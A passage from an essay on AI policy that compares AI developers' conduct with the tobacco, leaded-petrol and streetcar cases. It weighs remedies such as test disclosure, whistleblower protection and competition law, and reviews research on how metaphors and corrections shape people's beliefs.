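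Experts told Wei and colleagues that lobbying in the narrow sense was only part of the industry's influence. Agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. The companies' warnings of catastrophe could be an example of agenda-setting, but it is hard to say in which direction they move policy. By September 2026 members of Congress were citing those warnings as a reason to regulate the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

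### Stock in exchange for computing power

AI companies' deals look more like what the courts found in the National City Lines case than like the buying up of rivals predicted from the popular version of the streetcar story. In that case, suppliers bought a customer's stock and the customer promised to buy their buses, tyres and fuel. In January 2024 the FTC opened an inquiry into the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company with OpenAI and Anthropic, as South China Morning Post's *US opens antitrust probe on investments by Microsoft in OpenAI* reported. A year later, FTC staff wrote that such deals required the AI developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud computing. The staff report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

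A later deal followed the same pattern. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. The main difference from the streetcar case is that National City Lines promised to drop its other suppliers, while Anthropic also buys computing from Amazon and Google.

AI developers can treat smaller firms roughly, as they did the coding company Windsurf. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, and Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its leaders. But another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained of the company and kept its product running.

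New competitors have also kept appearing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free, downloadable model that came close to OpenAI's best on many tests. No American AI company has been able to keep such models off the market the way General Motors' partners could keep a new streetcar out of the cities under contract to them.

| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
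| Developers deny the risk in public | OpenAI denies in court that ChatGPT was responsible for a user's death | Chief executives warn of catastrophe and have endorsed a slower pace |
| They conceal evidence of harm | OpenAI's former exit agreements; its economists' complaints, which it disputes; untested allegations by states and private plaintiffs | Published tests and reports of misuse; the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra; evaluators whose reports the companies can redact but not veto |
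| They fund favourable research | OpenAI's undisclosed funding of FrontierMath; Meta's selective use of a public ranking | Neither case disputed a finding about harm, and developers publish some unfavourable results |
| They fight regulation | Meta's and OpenAI's positions on several measures; xAI's lawsuit; more than $100 million for Leading the Future | Anthropic's support for some laws and $20 million for candidates who favour safeguards |
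| They buy up or shut out rivals | Investments tied to computing contracts; Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf | Contracts that are not exclusive; strong new competitors such as DeepSeek |

### Which developer?

The table combines the conduct of several companies, and no single developer did everything in its middle column. Meta fits the predictions about regulation best, and the court documents about it are the most damaging, though they mostly concern its social networks. OpenAI faces the most allegations, but it also has the most widely used chatbot, so more people are in a position to complain. Anthropic fits the predictions about regulation worst, but it competes hard, and its public image as the careful company gives it a particular reason to hide a failure of care.

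Companies also differ in how much they disclose. In July 2025 Musk's xAI released its model Grok 4 without the safety report that competitors usually publish, and added one only the following month. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute graded seven developers on safety that summer. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and DeepSeek was one of two companies that failed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its grades partly reward companies for publishing documents, so they measure openness better than safety. They still show that evidence of candour at Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't apply to developers that publish much less.

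### How AI differs from cigarettes and leaded petrol

Doctors could count lung cancer patients in 1950, and after 1964 tobacco companies were denying a harm that scientists had already measured. A dispute about an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened can't take that form, because there are no victims to count. But the allegations about ChatGPT and teenagers involve actual people and recorded conversations, so researchers can study the alleged harm as they would with any other product.

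Leaded petrol in 1925 is a closer match for AI's future risks. Yandell Henderson was predicting slow damage that nobody could yet demonstrate, and the companies selling the product didn't know whether he was right. Today's developers are uncertain too. Anthropic, for example, employs researchers to work out why Claude behaves as it does.

Shared uncertainty makes a company less likely to conceal test results, because it has none to conceal, and more likely to avoid running the tests. Thomas Midgley told the Surgeon General that his companies had no experimental data shortly before they began selling leaded gasoline. The states' complaint that OpenAI tested its models too little is closer to this case than to the cigarette makers' secret files. If the complaint is true, a search for incriminating memos might find nothing, and a list of the tests that OpenAI considered and did not run would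 be better evidence.

AI also has benefits on a scale that cigarettes never had. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in Claude, told CBS News that the capabilities that let a model help make a biological weapon usually also let it help make vaccines. Banning cigarettes would have deprived smokers of a pleasure, but banning such a model could lead to some deaths while preventing others. Lead in gasoline had a benefit too, since it let engines get more from each gallon, but other fuels and additives could have provided much of it. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official interviewed by the Associated Press, prefers to compare AI with airlines, which are useful and dangerous and which people judge partly by how rarely they crash.

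The tobacco story has no real counterpart to the rivalry between states over AI. The cigarette companies could agree on a common policy in a New York hotel, and no foreign government stood to gain if Americans smoked less. Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only as much as their companies' lead over China's allows, because Chinese developers would otherwise overtake them. He has proposed agreements with China, beginning with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. He compares a possible limit on the speed of AI progress to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles.

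Developers can also use this rivalry as an excuse to oppose regulation. Branch says the industry spent years arguing that regulation would let China win the AI race. The argument is stronger against a pause in training new models, which could make a country lose its lead, than against a duty to report accidents or publish test results, which takes little of a developer's time or computing power.

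## What goes wrong when a precedent is misremembered?

Errors about history matter more for some AI rules than for others. A campaigner who gets the date of a memo wrong may still recommend a sensible law, but a mistake about how the harm came about may lead them to ask for a law that would not have prevented it.

### Waiting for the secret memo

People who know the tobacco story often expect the decisive evidence against a company to be hidden in its internal files. In AI policy, this expectation makes subpoenas and disclosure laws more appealing. It also gives legislators a reason to put off stricter rules until somebody leaks a document.

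A legislator in 1925 would have wasted time by waiting for a leaked company memo about leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson had already described the danger to city dwellers in the New York Times, and the companies had no secret measurements of it to leak. A memo also would not have given officials the power they needed to stop sales or the money they needed to study the exhaust fumes.

Some of the risks of AI are just as public, because the heads of the largest developers have repeatedly warned about them. Legislators can act now if they believe these predictions. If they doubt them, they would learn more from independent tests than from the companies' correspondence.

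### Looking for villains

Decent people can also take harmful risks when their employer gains from the risk and loses from caution. If policymakers misremember a precedent as the work of wicked executives, they may overlook this and focus on punishing or replacing such executives, or on favouring companies whose leaders seem decent.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay posted on an online forum, illustrates this with an artificial choice. An AI company must either accept a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no effect if the world survives, or lose 20% of its market share for certain. A company that cared only about money would take the gamble, because it would treat the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy and prefer a 10% chance of losing everything to a certain 20% loss.

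The essay then explains how the company could do this even if none of its employees wanted to. It might hire people who sincerely underestimate the risk. An employee who sees the danger might stay quiet because the company would hire a more compliant replacement. And if recognising the danger requires three facts, and three teams that never talk to each other know one fact each, nobody may recognise it. Growing companies tend to develop such habits without anyone planning them.

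The author thinks these mechanisms play some role in real AI companies but doesn't know how much each one matters. An OpenAI employee who replied thought that selective hiring was "very real", since people who worry about extinction often refuse to join, or they leave under stress. But he doubted that the company's division into teams much affected how worried people were, and said that people don't really get fired for caring about the risk. Another reader pointed out that staff at many AI companies believe the world is safer if their own company stays ahead of less careful ones, though they can't all be right.

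These are guesses by a few people, but they show why replacing a chief executive might change little. A rule that makes the gamble expensive for every developer would work on good and bad managers alike. The streetcar companies, which had to keep fares low and pave the streets while losing passengers, are a real example of incentives doing damage without a villain.

Correcting a misremembered precedent can go too far. Judge Kessler found that the cigarette makers had schemed to defraud smokers, and pointing to their incentives doesn't change that finding.

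### Overestimating what companies can do

In 1954 a court cancelled some of the contract restrictions on National City Lines, leaving it free to buy electric vehicles again, but the streetcars did not come back. Cheap roads, suburban growth and old franchise terms were still there. Believers in the streetcar conspiracy think a few companies decided how Americans would travel, so they would expect breaking up the companies or cancelling their contracts to have saved the streetcar.

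Legislators would make a similar mistake about AI if they wrote rules only for the two or three most famous American developers, assuming that those companies control the technology. Those companies can't stop a competitor such as DeepSeek from releasing a model that anyone can download. Rules for the leaders may still be worth having if their models are the most dangerous, but legislators would need a separate plan for other developers' models.

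Exaggerating a company's power can also discourage people from trying anything. If lobbyists had complete control over Congress, there would be no point in drafting a better bill.

### Treating a warning as proof of honesty

Dario Amodei contrasts his company's openness with the cigarette makers' silence. Someone who takes the contrast too far may conclude that a company that warns the public can be left to supervise itself.

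Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid or deceptive about its own products. Suppose also that 90% of candid developers would warn about AI in general, and that 60% of deceptive ones would too, because warnings attract attention and make the product sound powerful. After hearing a warning, the reader should think the developer is candid with probability (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 60%. The increase from 50% is too small to justify abolishing inspections. The figures are invented, but any reader who thinks deceptive companies often issue warnings will get a similar result.

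A warning about the whole industry is also weak evidence about a particular model. An admission is better evidence of honesty when it is specific and the company gives something up, as OpenAI did when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Treating a debunking as an acquittal

The accusation about Ford's crash tests never depended on the famous Pinto memo. But someone who learns that the memo doesn't show Ford deciding to let drivers burn may feel that Ford has been wronged and that the case for regulating car makers has collapsed.

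Refuting a story removes one reason for believing a conclusion but doesn't affect any others. If General Motors had done nothing wrong, the quality of OpenAI's tests would be the same. A debunker who wants to show that AI needs no new rules still has to discuss AI, as does a campaigner who wants new rules.

### Which remedy for which problem?

| What went wrong | Remedy that addresses it | Historical example | What it would not fix |
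|---|---|---|---|
| The company had evidence that others lacked | A duty to disclose test results; protection for whistleblowers | Nicotine and "light" cigarettes | Hazards that nobody has tested for |
| The company paid to make a sound finding look doubtful | Research money that the company doesn't control | Reviews of passive smoking | A risk that everybody accepts but nobody reduces |
| The danger was public, but nobody had to reduce it | Binding standards, and a regulator that can enforce them | Leaded petrol after 1925 | A standard that is too weak because the company hid evidence |
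| Suppliers used investments to shut out competitors | Competition law | National City Lines | A decline that had other causes |

A duty to disclose test results can backfire if the law doesn't also specify which tests to run. A company that can choose its tests has a reason not to run the ones it might fail. Thomas Midgley could have complied with such a law in 1922 by truthfully reporting that he had no data. The law therefore needs to include a list of required tests, and somebody outside the company has to keep it up to date.

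Whistleblowers can report missing tests as well as hidden results. A law that cancels agreements like OpenAI's old exit terms and lets staff go to a regulator would help with both problems, but not with dangers the staff haven't noticed.

A government could fund independent research without taxpayers' money by charging developers a fee and letting a separate body choose the researchers. This would cut the link between the sponsor and the result. Robert Kehoe's laboratory, which the lead industry paid for, shows what can happen when that link remains.

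Binding standards are the hardest of these remedies to transfer to AI. The Environmental Protection Agency could limit lead in gasoline to half a gram per gallon and measure it. No comparable unit exists for a model's tendency to deceive its users or help an attacker. Legislators could still require security measures, an incident report within a fixed number of days, or an outside test before release, all of which inspectors can check.

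Real cases often need more than one remedy. A disclosure law in 1925 would have exposed Emery Hayhurst as a paid consultant to Ethyl and weakened his assurances, but the Surgeon General would still have had no power to stop sales.

### Experiments on comparisons

These errors matter partly because historical comparisons seem to influence which policies people choose, though the effect in experiments is usually small.

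The best-known research is *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), which Matthijs Maas cites in his review of AI metaphors. Participants read a short report about rising crime in an invented city. The report called crime either a "beast" or a "virus" but gave the same statistics. According to The Stanford Daily, 71% of those who read "beast" in one of the experiments proposed more law enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". Only 15 of 485 participants named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report.

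Having the word in mind doesn't seem to be enough to change the solutions people propose. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review research on framing and describe a version of the experiment in which people listed a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. The two groups proposed similar solutions.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the work with a third version that called crime a "problem". They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and the metaphor made no difference in any of them. In the experiments that measured people's views beforehand, reading about crime increased their support for enforcement whichever word they saw. The first three experiments had about a 28% chance of detecting a small effect, so the fourth used more than 1,000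 people.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the original researchers, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that the disagreement came from one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. On a scale from 0 (pure social reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had rated these programmes at 59 in 2011 but at 37 in 2014. The researchers combined the fourth experiment with new data of their own and counted neighbourhood watch as reform. The "beast" metaphor then had the expected effect, with 34% choosing enforcement compared with 30% for the "virus". When they counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, as everyone had before, the effect reversed.

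A result is fragile if it reverses when researchers reclassify one answer, even for a good reason. Their next experiment is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch. They asked 521 people to choose between more police patrols and better education. Of those who had read "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who had read "virus". That gap of about 8 percentage points is roughly a third of the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment.

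Historical analogies may have an effect of similar size. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* cites a study in which appealing to a historical analogy raised support for a foreign policy action by about 7%. But people also choose analogies that suit the opinions they already have. When Schuman and Corning examined which past war Americans compared with the war in Iraq, 84% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans chose Vietnam. A survey can't show whether the opinion or the analogy came first, but few of those Republicans can have lacked information about Vietnam.

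If AI policy works the same way, correcting the streetcar story will convert few committed campaigners. It could still influence undecided people, and it may change which law the campaigners ask for.

### Experiments on corrected stories

Psychologists have also studied what happens after people learn that a story is false. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) describes the usual experiment, in which people read about a warehouse fire and are told that someone had stored flammable liquids carelessly. They later read that no such liquids caused the fire. Many still mention the liquids when asked what could have caused the explosions, even though they remember the details of the report.

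One explanation is that the correction leaves people without a cause for the fire, and they prefer a discredited cause to none. In some experiments the effect disappeared when the correction supplied another cause, such as arson. Explaining where the false claim came from may be less useful. In the second of their two experiments, Connor Desai and Reimers found no sign that attributing the falsehood to a lie or to an honest mistake made a correction work better.

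For the streetcar story, this suggests that explaining the five-cent fare and the paving duties helps more than pointing out that Bradford Snell had a policy to promote.

Accusations against people have given less consistent results. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) had Americans read mock social media posts about invented politicians. Some politicians faced an accusation of misconduct that a second post refuted, and others faced no accusation. Across two experiments with 954 people in total, participants rated the cleared politicians about half a standard deviation lower than those who were never accused. Two days later the difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. It remained even among cases in which people correctly remembered which posts they had seen, so forgetting the refutation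 can't be the whole explanation.

Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, tried something similar with an ordinary man called John. Participants read 27 statements about him, including a damaging one that a later statement withdrew. When the false claim was that John had kicked his dog in the head, people still thought less of him after it was withdrawn. In the other two experiments, including one where the claim was that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, the withdrawal seemed to restore their opinion of him completely. The combined effect was −0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.09), so there may have been no effect at all.

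Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that a false accusation may last longer when it fits what people already believe about a group, such as politicians. Large companies could be another such group. If so, a false story about an oil company would be harder to correct than one about John, but these experiments did not test that.

Averages across many studies look more precise than they are. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that some influence survives a correction, though the average correlation was tiny (−0.05). Corrections worked less well when people had heard the false claim many times or when the correction came late. The streetcar story was both repeated often and corrected late. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections had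 a much weaker effect on real misinformation (a correlation of 0.14) than on claims researchers had made up (0.48).

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, gives a reason to distrust such figures. He examined a meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin which reported that attempts to correct scientific misinformation had, on average, failed. Some of the studies measured how far people's beliefs moved towards the truth, and others measured how much of the false belief remained. Averaging the two is like averaging the five pounds a dieter has lost with the five still to lose and concluding that the diet did nothing. When Simmons separated the two kinds of study, he found that people had corrected their beliefs substantially (0.48 standard deviations) but not completely (−0.39). He advises against quoting even these numbers, because the studies differ so much from one another.

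Films can also distort how people remember history. *Historical movies help students learn*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes experiments in which people read accurate texts about history and watched clips from popular films on the same subjects. They were tested a week later, according to *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*. When a film contradicted the text, people gave the film's version as much as half the time. A general warning that films can be inaccurate did not help, but a specific warning about the error removed the effect. In a follow-up, researchers told viewers to look for mistakes themselves, but this did not reduce the misinformation they learned.

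A teacher who shows *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* would therefore do better to say that General Motors never owned the Red Cars than to say that Hollywood films aren't always accurate.

### Is strict testing a delaying tactic?

Cigarette makers spent decades asking for more research, so a historian who asks for better evidence about a precedent can sound like them. The comparison is partly fair, because someone could keep a committee debating the history of streetcars for a year to avoid discussing AI.

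But the cigarette makers were questioning whether their product caused cancer, while a critic of the streetcar story is questioning an illustration, which the committee can quickly drop before continuing its work. Delay becomes a problem only if the committee has made its case depend on the story, and campaigners are harder to delay if they have checked their history.

"Alexander's question", about what evidence would change one's mind, can be put to critics too, as a way to detect bad faith. A critic who names a document or a figure in advance, and accepts it when it turns up, is behaving differently from Kehoe, who left himself free to decide what counted as an "actual hazard". Critics should also be as strict with debunkings as with scandals.

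### Can high stakes excuse a rough story?

When a mistake could be catastrophic, waiting for a historian to check a precedent may seem irresponsible. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 million a year and the accident it guards against would cost $2 billion. The rule is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by more than half a percentage point. If the popular version of a precedent suggests a reduction of three points and the accurate version suggests one, the rule is worthwhile either way, so acting on the popular version is reasonable despite the error.

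If a misremembered story points to the wrong cause, a rule based on it may not make the accident any less likely. Spending $10 million on such a rule would be a waste, even if the accident would cost $2 trillion. The rule could also do harm, because legislators who have just passed one AI law may be reluctant to start on another.

A rough precedent is a better basis for measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and useful against several causes, such as reporting serious incidents. For an expensive or permanent measure, it is worth knowing how the harm happened. If someone already has good technical reasons to fear a catastrophe, a doubtful story about petrol adds very little to them and gives opponents an easy target.

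### What if the company destroyed the records?

A rule that counts only documents as evidence would reward companies for shredding them. It would also punish companies that keep thorough minutes, because their critics would have more to quote.

The solution is to treat the destruction as evidence too. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company hid a hazard, then learns that it deleted its safety files a week after receiving a subpoena. If 40% of guilty companies would do that and only 5% of innocent ones, the chance of guilt rises to (0.4 × 0.3) ÷ (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7), or 77%. If it instead deleted the files under a ten-year-old policy of deleting all old email, which 90% of guilty and 80% of innocent companies might have, the chance rises only to 33%. American courts make a similar distinction, and may let a jury assume that evidence one side destroyed on purpose was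 unfavorable to that side.

Neither calculation shows what was in the files, so campaigners still can't assume the files support their theory. It is better to prevent such gaps in the record, and a law could do this by requiring AI developers to keep their safety tests, and the decisions they based on them, for a fixed number of years. This would protect honest developers from suspicion as well as expose dishonest ones.

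### Three arguments, rewritten

The first of these invented arguments uses the tobacco story:

> Cigarette companies knew they were killing people and hid it. AI companies are just as greedy, so they must be hiding proof that their models are deadly. The government should shut them down.

The history supports a narrower version:

By the early 1970s cigarette companies knew from their own research that "light" cigarettes were unlikely to be healthier, but they kept selling them to worried smokers. For some time regulators understood the problem less well than the companies did. AI developers also test their products in private. That doesn't show that any of them is hiding a serious danger, but we can't rule it out by taking their word for it. Developers should have to give a regulator the results of specified safety tests, and the law should protect employees who report that something is missing.

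A critic can no longer rebut the argument by pointing out that the link between smoking and lung cancer was public from 1950. The argument also no longer includes the demand to close the companies, because nothing in the history of cigarettes could show that AI models are dangerous enough to justify closing them.

The second argument is about leaded petrol:

> General Motors knew that leaded petrol would poison a generation, and it buried a safe alternative. AI companies know what they are doing too. Congress should force them to open their archives.

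Here the remedy has to change as well as the history:

In 1925 experts publicly warned that lead from exhausts would slowly poison people in cities. The companies had not done the research to answer them, and no federal official had the power to stop sales. For the next forty years, the industry paid for most of the research. Experts are now publicly warning about AI. If they are right, a regulator will need its own money for testing and the power to restrict a model that fails.

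This version doesn't claim that the warnings about AI are right. Readers who doubt the warnings will want technical evidence, but they can still agree that someone should be able to act if that evidence emerges.

The third argument opposes regulation and relies on a debunking:

> The story that General Motors killed the streetcar is a myth. People simply preferred cars. The fuss about cloud companies buying stakes in AI developers is the same conspiracy theory, and the government should ignore it.

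Its author can keep the conclusion that new laws are unnecessary, but has to argue for it differently:

> American streetcars were losing passengers before General Motors invested in National City Lines, and most of the cities that gave up streetcars had no connection to that company. The case is therefore poor evidence that an investor can eliminate a better technology, and it doesn't justify banning cloud companies from investing in AI developers. General Motors and the other suppliers did break the law by combining their investments with contracts that shut out competitors. But prosecutors won those convictions under an existing law, and anyone who wants a new one should explain what the existing law fails to cover.

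A supporter of new rules could cite the same court records in reply. The suppliers made their deals in 1938 and 1939, the jury convicted them in 1949, General Motors paid a $5,000 fine, and National City Lines was not free to buy electric vehicles again until the end of 1954. The debate would then be about whether competition law works quickly enough for an industry in which an AI model can be out of date within a year.
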